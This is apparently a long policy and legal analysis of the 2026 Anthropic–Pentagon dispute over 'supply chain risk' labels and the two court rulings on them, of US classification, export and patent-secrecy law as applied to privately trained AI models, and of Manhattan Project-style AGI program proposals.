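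Relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon worsened after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026. An Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad, and press reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the Maduro raid. Michael later wrote that the question raised concerns that Anthropic might disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

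On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label the company a "supply chain risk," a designation meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry for national defense, to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

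Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the label. Hegseth also said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal decision on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

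### Two labels under two laws

Hegseth had based the labels on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. On March 9 it sued in San Francisco over the label based on a defense procurement law, and it petitioned the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, over the label based on a 2018 law. Congress gave only the D.C. Circuit the power to review decisions under the 2018 law.

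| | Defense procurement law (10 U.S.C. 3252) | Supply Chain Security Act (41 U.S.C. 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Much the same list, but ending in "manipulate" |
| Court | U.S. District Court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
| Result | Struck down, August 27, 2026 | Upheld 2–1, September 25, 2026 |

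The two courts also approached the government's claims differently. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the President's order, Hegseth's boycott and the first label on March 26 while the case went on. In Washington, three judges refused on April 8 to suspend the second label. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

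### The California ruling

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She held that the procurement law targets covert acts, such as planting malicious code, and not a company's open insistence on contract terms. She found that the Pentagon had no articulable reason to expect sabotage. She reasoned that if stubborn bargaining made a supplier an adversary, the limits Congress put on the Secretary's power would be meaningless.

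The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. The law allows exclusion only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Hegseth asserted that they were not, but there was no sign that anyone had considered them. The Pentagon's own rules require a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

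The government's account of the danger changed during the case. On March 17 Michael swore that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, after Anthropic had explained that it could not access a deployed model, Michael wrote only about the risk in future updates. By the summer the government accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its case rested on whether it could trust Anthropic.

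Lin concluded that the real motive was to punish Anthropic for publicly criticizing the government, which violates the First Amendment. Her evidence included the timing of the President's order, which came a day after Amodei's public refusal, and Michael's memo, in which he wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press." The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic.

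Lin held that Anthropic had not shown that the President lacked any authority to order every agency to stop using a company's products. But she struck down the agencies' actions because they were retaliatory and denied Anthropic a hearing. The ruling leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic through its normal purchasing procedures.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reached the opposite result on the second label in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority read the 2018 law to cover anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Katsas wrote that Anthropic's intentions could be noble, but that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The news site Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes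 the opinion in detail.

Anthropic's lack of a remote off switch did not persuade the majority, because the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version. The Pentagon could avoid new versions only by keeping an old model indefinitely, and the judges did not think the Pentagon had to use AI "trapped in amber." This description of the technology is fair, and it applies equally to OpenAI, Google and every other company that sells a model it trained itself.

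The majority also accepted Hegseth's choice of a complete exclusion. Ending only the Pentagon's own contract would have left Claude in products that Pentagon contractors supply, and the judges held that he could make "a clean break" without examining each contractor's uses. Lin had been more skeptical, noting that Michael's memo did not mention subcontractors and that ordinary purchasing rules already seemed to offer ways to deal with them.

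On free speech, Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. The judges also held that any failure to give Anthropic advance notice did no harm, because the company got a chance to respond afterward and failed to change Hegseth's mind.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" to mean deliberate and deceptive acts because it comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function." In her view, Congress did not aim the law at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

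The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower procurement law, so the two decisions are compatible as readings of different statutes. They are harder to reconcile on motive. Both courts looked at the same few weeks of negotiation and public argument, but Lin found punishment for speech and the D.C. Circuit found a dispute over a contract term. Lin's view fits the evidence better, because the government told her court that it feared secret changes to the model whatever the contract said. If that was the fear, signing the disputed clause would not have removed the supposed danger.

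Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Until the court acts, the second label remains in force, and the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work.

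### What the other labs accepted

On February 24 Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced a deal for the Pentagon's classified networks on the night of February 27, hours after the break with Anthropic. By OpenAI's account, the Pentagon may use its models for all lawful purposes, and the contract refers to existing laws and military policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI also kept control of the safety filters around its models. After public criticism, the two sides added wording against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans.

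Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a staff memo that soon leaked. He was a competitor who had just lost the business, but the two companies' positions did differ. OpenAI accepted limits that mostly follow the law and the Pentagon's own policies, which the government can change. Anthropic wanted to keep its two prohibitions even where the law permits the prohibited use.

OpenAI's filters may not be much safer legally than Anthropic's contract terms. A filter that blocks a military user's request denies a function of the product, and on the D.C. Circuit majority's reading, the company's good intentions don't matter. For now, OpenAI depends on the Pentagon remaining satisfied with the arrangement.

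xAI had accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work earlier that same week. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements for its classified networks with a group of companies that included OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. Some of the companies' own staff disagreed with the Pentagon's treatment of their rival, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity.

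### Leverage on both sides

The $200 million agreement gave the Pentagon little leverage over Anthropic compared with the label and the boycott. Anthropic told the California court that, if the measures took full effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and related customers, and its 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars," at least ten times the agreement's ceiling. These are Anthropic's own estimates as the plaintiff, and they include losses from the boycott, which the government no longer defends in court.

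Some of the damage came before any judge had ruled. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the label. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its Food and Drug Administration work, which is unrelated to defense. A government can evidently put heavy pressure on a supplier with an order that turns out to be illegal, because customers react to the announcement weeks or months before a court rules.

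The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit. It argued that a company may decline the government's business, but cannot become embedded in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations." That is a good reason for the Pentagon to change suppliers, which Anthropic had offered to help it do, but it does not explain why Hegseth also told companies that did not use Claude for military work to stop dealing with Anthropic.

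Anthropic succeeded in refusing the two uses. No court has ordered it to permit them, and Hegseth did not carry out his threat to invoke the Defense Production Act. The government also remained interested in its products. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and held talks with senior White House officials about working together on it. According to news reports that month, the National Security Agency and NASA were already starting to use the model while government lawyers were defending the label in two courts.

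Refusing would be harder for a lab with fewer other customers or a less capable model. Refusal also doesn't prevent misuse of models the lab has already delivered. The Pentagon could have used its existing copy of Claude for mass surveillance without Anthropic knowing, and if Anthropic had found out, its remedy would have been a claim for breach of contract.

Both supply chain laws deal with what the government and its contractors buy, and neither gives the Pentagon authority over who visits a lab's data centers or what the lab trains there. Hegseth used them to push a leading lab out of military work, and a lab shut out of defense contracts is a poor candidate for protection as a defense facility. The D.C. Circuit ruling does help the exemption argument, because two of the three judges were willing to accept the Secretary's judgment about a security risk on a thin record. Katsas wrote that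 "in our Republic" it is the President and the Secretary who must balance the competing risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). A President who declared a training run too sensitive for foreign inspectors would ask judges for the same deference.

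## When a private lab's work becomes classified

Information is classified when the government has formally marked it secret, and only cleared people may see it. A President's declaration that a training run is vital to national security does not classify anything about it. An executive order limits who may classify information and what they may classify. Other laws make nuclear weapons data secret automatically, let the patent office bar an inventor from disclosing an invention, or require a license to export technology. These laws differ greatly in how they apply to a company that trains and owns its own models.

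### What officials may classify

Most government secrets fall under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009. The White House's *21st Century Government* gives the full text. The order was still in effect in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), a notice from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the classification system.

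Only an official with written authority may classify information, and the information must fit one of eight categories, such as weapons systems, intelligence sources or "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security." The official must reasonably expect that disclosure would damage national security and must be able to identify or describe the damage. The information must also be owned or controlled by the government, or produced by or for it.

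An official would have little trouble finding a category for a frontier model or describing the damage if, for example, a rival government stole the weights of a model that can break into computer networks. But the order defines "information" as knowledge that the government owns, produces or controls, so knowledge that belongs only to a company falls outside the order, however dangerous it is.

The order does not define "control," the vaguest of these words. An ambitious official could argue that a contract, a grant or a copy on a government server amounts to control. But the order bars officials from classifying information if there is significant doubt about the need, or in order to restrain competition or conceal violations of law. They also may not classify basic research unless it clearly relates to national security.

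Courts would probably do little for a company that thought an official had broken these rules, because the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. Someone with authorized access to the information can challenge its classification status inside the government, then appeal to a panel of senior officials. In August 2026 the panel had more than 1,200 appeals of various kinds pending, more than half of them because an agency had missed a deadline.

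### A model on the Pentagon's network

If the Pentagon buys a commercial model that a lab trained with investors' money and also sells to banks, the purchase does not make the lab's own copy classified. The government did not produce the weights, and the lab did not produce them for the government. Microsoft Windows likewise runs on military networks without being secret on home computers. What officers type into the model, and what it answers, may well be classified, since the government produces that material in the course of its own work. Security staff will also guard the copy on a secret network.

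The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system the armed forces depend on without federal knowledge and approval. A lawyer could use this requirement to argue that the Pentagon's copy of the system is under government control. The argument doesn't extend to the lab's other copies, which the company can still change and sell as it likes.

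Fine-tuning a model on classified data would almost certainly make its weights classified. Under the order, anyone who restates classified information or generates it "in new form" must carry the secrecy markings over to the new material, and a model trained on secret reports may repeat parts of them. The lab would also have made the fine-tuned version for the government, which separately satisfies the order's test.

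When a lab trains a separate version of a model on classified reports, the original stays unclassified because nothing secret went into it. If the lab put those reports into the training data for its next general model, the commercial product would contain secrets and the lab could not sell it to the public. Labs therefore have a commercial reason to keep classified work in a separate version, which leaves the large training runs that a treaty would cover outside the classification system.

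If a contractor believes that something it has produced needs classification, it must protect the material and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide. To classify the material, the agency must show that the government owns or controls it, or that the contractor produced it for the government.

### Weights the government never bought

A lab that trains a model with private money and never sells it to the government has the strongest defense against classification. Officials can classify the weights only if the government first gains ownership or control of them, or if Congress passes a new law.

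The June 2, 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* told agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber abilities. Under it, a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order makes this access subject to confidentiality and intellectual property protections, which suggests that the company keeps control. The Food and Drug Administration likewise holds drug companies' trade secrets without classifying them.

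The June order does classify the government's own testing process. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is capable enough for the framework to cover it. The government may share its assessments with developers "as appropriate," so a lab might not be allowed to see what the NSA concluded about its own model.

The administration has also kept the voluntary framework private. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the public and much of the industry do not know which models it covers, what the thresholds are or which partners get early access. In a coalition letter on September 9, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged the President to publish the framework.

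By October the government still had not done so. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed, among other unknowns, whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could matter more to inspectors than classification. A lab that had promised Washington not to show its model to foreigners might have to turn inspectors away even if nothing in the building was classified. But the promise would bind only labs that had joined the framework, and the government could release them from it.

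### Secret from birth

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created Restricted Data, a category of nuclear information that is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, without an official deciding to classify it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*, a history of the system, describes the act as continuing the Manhattan Project's rigid secrecy. The 1954 version covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified the data.

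A private lab's work can be classified even if no government money or contract is involved. *AI “Born Secret”?*, by Zhang and Henderson, mentions John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 from public sources, and whose work the government classified. Anyone who communicates Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so, commits a crime. The Attorney General can also ask a court to block a disclosure in advance.

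In 1979, the government went to court to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It is the only case that has directly tested the "born secret" rule against the First Amendment. The article's writer, Howard Morland, had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and worked out how the bomb operates. The government conceded that much of the science was already public, but argued that the article combined concepts nobody had disclosed together before.

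American courts almost never let the government block publication in advance, which lawyers call prior restraint. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Under the test drawn from the opinions in that case, the government must show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In the *Progressive* case, Judge Robert Warren found that a recipe for a hydrogen bomb could meet that test and ordered the magazine not to publish while the case continued. He also seems to have assumed that the magazine had reason to expect harm once the government had shown that the information was dangerous.

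The order held for about six months. Then another newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter containing much the same information, and the government dropped its case before an appeals court could rule. The doctrine has therefore been upheld once, in a preliminary ruling by one trial judge that no other court has to follow, and the case concerned a weapon whose effects nobody disputed. Still, the judge was willing to enforce secrecy on a private person who had never seen a classified document. The secrecy did not last long once other people had worked out the same thing.

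### When a model works out a bomb design

A lab could be in Morland's position if its model produced a new insight into nuclear weapons design. The insight would immediately be Restricted Data, even if nobody at the company had a security clearance. Another section of the Atomic Energy Act requires anyone who makes an invention useful in producing or using special nuclear material to report it to the government within 180 days, unless a patent application already describes it.

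The status of the model itself is less clear. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if a company publishes the weights and people can extract nuclear secrets from them, the weights may be born secret, or at least the portion that holds those secrets. If the company keeps the weights private and its filters reliably block such answers, perhaps only the outputs would be born secret. Classifying only a portion of the weights would be hard, because researchers can't yet reliably locate where a large model stores a particular piece of knowledge. A cautious official might treat all the weights as Restricted Data.

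The Atomic Energy Act is the most promising basis in existing law for the exemption argument, since it applies to privately trained weights without a contract, a purchase or a new statute. The act forbids exchanging Restricted Data with other nations except as the law authorizes. If foreign inspectors wanted to question a model with its filters off, and the model could explain how to build a warhead, the government would have a sound legal reason to refuse.

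The route is also narrow, because Restricted Data covers what a model can reveal about nuclear weapons and materials, but not how many chips the lab used or how long the training run lasted. Labs also have good reason to keep users from getting this knowledge. In 2025 Anthropic announced a filter, developed with the government's nuclear weapons agency, that flags suspicious conversations about nuclear technology.

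### Patents and exports

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order inventors to keep their inventions secret, even if they have no connection with the government. The patent office shows sensitive applications to defense agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the office issues a secrecy order and withholds the patent. An order lasts up to a year, but the office can renew it, and the applicant can claim compensation. These orders troubled Congress, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) examined them alongside cryptography and Restricted Data.

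This law can apply to a new training method only if the lab seeks a patent on it. A lab can avoid an order by keeping the method as a trade secret, which many labs prefer anyway. Labs don't ordinarily patent model weights.

Export controls can apply to unclassified work. A company needs a license to send listed goods, software or technology abroad, but can still use and sell them at home. The rules also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export to that person's country. A foreign inspector could therefore need a license to read controlled files in a Texas data center, much as chemical inspectors already need permission to see technology covered by the arms export rules.

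The government came closest to restricting model weights themselves with an export rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It would have required licenses to export the unpublished weights of the most advanced models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. A later administration could bring it back without asking Congress. But an export control lets the government decide whether to allow each disclosure, so a government that had agreed to inspections could issue the licenses.

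The four laws treat the same lab quite differently, depending on which piece of its work is in question:

| What the lab has | Ordinary classification | Restricted Data | Patent secrecy order | Export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A commercial model it also sells to the Pentagon | Covers the Pentagon's inputs and outputs, not the lab's weights | Only if the model can reveal nuclear secrets | Only for a method in a patent application | Possible if a rule lists the weights |
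| A version fine-tuned on classified data | Covers the tuned version, not the original | Only if the data included nuclear secrets, or the model can reveal them | Only for a method in a patent application | Possible, but classification already restricts disclosure |
| Weights trained privately and never sold to the government | Does not apply | Only if the model can reveal nuclear secrets | Only for a method in a patent application | Possible if a rule lists the weights |
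| A discovery about nuclear weapons design | Unnecessary, because the Atomic Energy Act applies | Applies at once | Possible if the lab files an application | Nuclear export rules apply |

### Proposals to classify AI research

No published law or order had classified a lab's privately trained weights or its training methods by December 2026. The June memorandum offers "willing" companies help with vetting employees and protecting data centers, and tells agencies to plan high-security computing facilities for their own AI work. It also promised a classified annex within 90 days. Outsiders can't know what the annex contains, but the memorandum is addressed to government agencies, which must carry it out within existing law.

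*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines a scheme, modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, in which agencies would classify dangerous AI research even when private companies carried it out. The aim would be to keep terrorists and rival states from getting methods for building very capable models. Mark and Scher compare chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science, which implies that controlling chips alone would not be enough.

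No existing law appears to let the government impose secrecy on a whole branch of AI research. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court has required clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance, and such secrecy would surely qualify. The Defense Production Act is a poor basis for it because Congress wrote the Act to secure supplies for national defense, whereas a secrecy order restricts access.

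Even a new statute would run into the First Amendment. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a ban on publishing AI research as a prior restraint, so the government would have to meet the same test as in the *Progressive* case. In 1979, the government could point to the destructive power of hydrogen bombs. Mark and Scher saw no comparable demonstration of AI's destructive power when they wrote in September 2025. The classified cyber tests that the President ordered nine months later suggest that officials now have a more specific danger in mind, but no court has considered whether that danger would meet the test.

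Weights might be easier to restrict than research. Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, since they instruct a machine and no one reads them to learn another person's ideas. Training algorithms probably are protected, because engineers read, teach and discuss them. These methods are also easier to leak, because an employee who changes jobs can remember a training technique, while stealing weights requires copying an enormous file.

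Enforcement would be hard in other ways too. Prosecutors may have to reveal more secrets in court to prove that someone leaked one, and Mark and Scher doubt that the government could police research that people can share, and sometimes carry out, on personal computers. Zhang and Henderson question the approach even for nuclear secrets. They suggest that if Morland and Phillips could reconstruct those secrets from public material, and AI models make that easier for everyone, governments might do better to focus on later steps rather than the information. For a bomb, an obvious one is getting plutonium or enriched uranium.

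### Secrecy and inspection

Classification determines who may see information, but whether inspectors may enter a building is a separate decision. Foreign inspectors have visited American military bases under arms control treaties while their hosts kept secret equipment covered. The Atomic Energy Act allows officials to declassify nuclear data to help verify such treaties. The President can refuse a chemical weapons inspection at a site with no classified information, such as a paint factory.

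An AI treaty would create new government information, because labs would have to report their chips and training runs to a national authority. Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something sensitive that the separate facts do not. The government might therefore classify its list of the country's largest training runs, even though each lab remained free to publish its own entry.

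The main practical difference between refusing inspectors and classifying a lab's work is whether the company remains free to share its records. If the President only kept inspectors out, a company that disagreed could still publish its records or invite private auditors, unless an export rule or a contract prevented it. If the work were lawfully classified, an employee who gave the same records to an inspectorate without permission could go to prison.

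## Government-run programs: the Manhattan Project proposal and the Genesis Mission

Classifying a private lab's work would limit what its staff could share, but shareholders would still own the models and managers would still choose what to train. Some proposals go further and call for the government to sponsor or run a program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at practically any mental task. Supporters usually compare such a program to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. President Trump also compared the Genesis Mission, a national program for using AI in science, to the Manhattan Project when he launched it in November 2025.

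People apply the Manhattan Project comparison to arrangements that differ widely in who pays, who owns the results, who directs the work, and who may know about it. Ownership and direction matter most for inspections. The government can keep visitors out of a building it owns, as with an arsenal, and it can order its own program to start or stop a training run. Secrecy matters because other countries can't ask to inspect a program they have never heard of. Public money alone does little to limit inspections, since the government also pays for a great deal of university research that anyone can read.

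### The original Manhattan Project

In 1942 the US Army took over the effort to build an atomic bomb and put General Leslie Groves in charge. The project cost about $2 billion and employed roughly 130,000 people at its peak. Contractors did much of the work. DuPont, a chemical company, built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State for its costs plus a one-dollar fee. Union Carbide ran one of the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and the University of California managed the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico. The government owned the plants, the uranium and plutonium, and the bombs, and Groves decided what the contractors had to deliver.

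Groves also compartmentalized the work, so most of the staff knew only their own task. Most members of Congress approved the money without knowing its purpose, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became President in April 1945. The secrecy was much less effective against Soviet intelligence. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets the design of the plutonium bomb, and they tested a close copy in August 1949.

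The Manhattan Project was state-run in all four respects. In an AI program modeled on it, the government would train models in its own data center and own the weights, a general or senior official would choose the training runs, and staff would need security clearances. None of the recent proposals specifies all four features.

### Aschenbrenner's prediction

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known modern version of the Manhattan Project proposal in June 2024. His essay series *Situational Awareness* predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He reasoned that AI able to do AI research would speed up its own improvement, so superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could follow soon after AGI. He argued that the first country to build it might gain a decisive military advantage, and he thought no government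 would leave that to a startup.

He also thought that no government should. He thought the labs guarded their model weights and research so badly that China could steal both, and that only the government had the vetting, secure buildings and counterintelligence staff to prevent it. He preferred an elected government's chain of command to a chief executive's. He hoped that a clear American lead would leave time to make the systems safe, which he thought companies racing one another would not take.

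Aschenbrenner imagined labs and cloud companies agreeing, more or less voluntarily, to join a single effort. He did not expect the government to seize the labs, and compared the likely relationship to the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site. National security officials would direct the work and control who knew about it, while private companies would supply much of the computing. He left open who would own the model weights.

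By December 2026 only some of this had happened. The Pentagon runs several labs' models on its classified networks, and a voluntary framework lets the government examine models with strong cyber abilities before release. Each lab still decides what to train and competes with the others. Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, so it is too early to call the prediction wrong.

### What the congressional commission asked for

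Five months after Aschenbrenner's essays, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a similar request. Congress created the commission in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China, and its members can only advise. The first recommendation in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is for Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. All 12 commissioners approved the report, which lists this proposal among the ten most important of its 32 recommendations.

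The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" and said in the same sentence that such systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task." An AI that does most jobs as well as a typical employee would meet the first standard but not the second, so it's unclear when the program would have reached its goal.

The commission asked Congress to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority," and the funding to go with it, for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Agencies can normally commit only the funds that Congress has already approved, often a year at a time. A multiyear contract would make it easier for a company to justify building a data center for the program.

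The Secretary of Defense would also give a "DX" rating to items in the AI supply chain. Under rules based on the Defense Production Act, suppliers must fill rated orders before ordinary commercial ones, and DX orders before all others. The Pentagon reserves the rating for a few programs, such as its new ballistic missile submarines. The rating would let the AGI program get chips and power equipment before hospitals, banks or outside labs.

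Neither measure would make the program state-run as the Manhattan Project was. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed it, told Axios (2025) that it would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. He added that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program were also carried out through contracts with industry. That is largely true, but DuPont never owned Hanford or the plutonium it made there. If the AGI contracts resembled the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with the labs, the companies would keep their model weights and data centers.

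The recommendation also doesn't mention secrecy or specify who would direct the research. Tong's *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, a Reuters story published the day the report was released, noted that the commission gave no specific investment strategies either. Of the four features, only the source of the money is clear.

### The evidence that China was racing

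The case for a race depends on China being a close competitor, but the chapter behind the recommendation, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), describes a large American lead. It found that the United States was ahead in AI models, total compute and cloud services, and that America and its partners led in advanced chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 67 percent of the world's cloud market, against about 8 percent for the three biggest Chinese providers. Chinese chipmakers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors, and the commission did not expect China to catch up at scale in high-end AI chips with its existing technology.

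Governments in China had put more than $150 billion into semiconductors since 2014, and in 2017 Beijing set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. It also planned to raise the country's total computing power by half between 2023 and 2025. Beijing wanted a strong AI industry, but the chapter's key findings mention no Chinese program to build AGI. A passage on Chinese reactions to American progress also refers to a model called "ChatGPT-3," which never existed, so the chapter probably needed a more careful review by someone who knew the field.

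At a hearing on the report, Kuiken said that if China got there first, the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage," according to The Washington Times (2024). He told Axios that Washington should assume it could be surprised at any time by how advanced China was, and should not count on its intelligence agencies for a warning. In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones, which gave his point some support.

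Fear of surprise is a good reason to watch China closely and protect American research, but a weaker reason to announce a race, because the announcement could persuade Beijing to start one. The chapter also criticizes China's state-directed system as inefficient and cites research finding that most of its government investment funds fall short of their goals. The recommendation includes no explanation of why a program directed from Washington would do better.

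Congress did not take up the proposal. In February 2025, Axios reported that lawmakers were mostly busy with the budget and that the commissioners were still circulating the report to them and to administration officials. No public law had created an AGI program by December 2026. The closest program the government has launched is the Genesis Mission, which is based on an executive order and has a different aim.

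### The case for Apollo

Some critics accepted the need for a huge national program but thought the commission had chosen the wrong model. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen, a former American diplomat at the RAND research organization, and Craig Martell, the first head of the Pentagon's AI office, called for a program more like Apollo. They noted that the Manhattan and Apollo programs each cost about 0.4 percent of GDP a year, or roughly $100 billion today. The Manhattan Project was a secret military effort to build one weapon, while Apollo was a public civilian program whose guidance and propulsion technology had both civilian and military uses.

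Their main argument is that a secret military AGI project could damage public trust in AI. They blame nuclear power's slow growth in the United States on its association with the bomb and on the fear of radiation, although by their count it had caused only 11 deaths there in 70 years. They warn that AI's growth could slow for similar reasons. They also argue that the project would give a great deal of power to a few officials, which is a poor fit for a democracy.

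Chessen and Martell also doubted that the United States would win a race to build giant projects. China planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035 and was adding power generation five times as fast. They expected the advantage to go to whichever country used AI best across its economy, so their program would pay for AI education, help small businesses adopt the technology, and expand the energy supply. It would also fund safety research and kinds of AI that the labs neglect.

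Chessen and Martell disagree with Aschenbrenner mainly about how suddenly the benefits of AGI would arrive. If the first country to build it gained a decisive advantage within months, keeping the method secret would justify almost any sacrifice. Chessen and Martell think AGI will be more like electricity, which enriched the countries that wired their factories and homes. Events in 2026 fit their view so far, since several labs have released models of similar ability, though an abrupt jump could still come.

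Even an Apollo-style program would keep some secrets. Chessen and Martell describe the most expensive models as critical national assets that need protection from theft, but argue that attempts to keep general knowledge about AGI secret would fail. A lab can publish research and still guard its weights, as most of the leading labs already do to some extent. Inspectors could then learn a good deal about the program without access to the model itself.

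The proposals differ most on direction and secrecy, and all of them are vague about ownership:

| Program | Who pays | Who owns the results | Who directs the work | Who may know about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Government | Government | Army | Cleared staff, each for their own task |
| Aschenbrenner's project | Government and companies | Left open | National security officials | Cleared staff at a secure site |
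| The commission's program | Government | Left open, though contracts could let companies keep their models | Left to the executive branch | Left open |
| Chessen and Martell's program | Mostly government | Left open, apart from shared national data | Civilian agencies, with states and companies | The public, except for sensitive models |

### How rivals might respond

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that an American Manhattan Project for AI would invite sabotage. Its data centers would be too large to hide, and if China believed the project was about to produce a system that could dominate it, waiting would look more dangerous than acting. China could steal the research, corrupt a training run with a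 cyberattack, cut the power or, in the extreme case, bomb the site. The United States would have the same reasons to stop a Chinese project.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They thought it could be stable if each side could see roughly what the other was doing and neither tried to pull ahead. They suggested building the largest data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also raised the possibility of AI-assisted inspections, which might check whether a project kept to its declared limits without exposing its secrets.

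The comparison to nuclear weapons has problems. A missile launch is easy to recognize, but nobody has defined the point at which a training run becomes threatening enough to attack. A lab that saves copies of its model during training might lose only days or weeks of work to sabotage. Better algorithms could also produce a sudden advance without a visible increase in chips. China would presumably fear a private American company with superintelligence about as much as an American agency with it.

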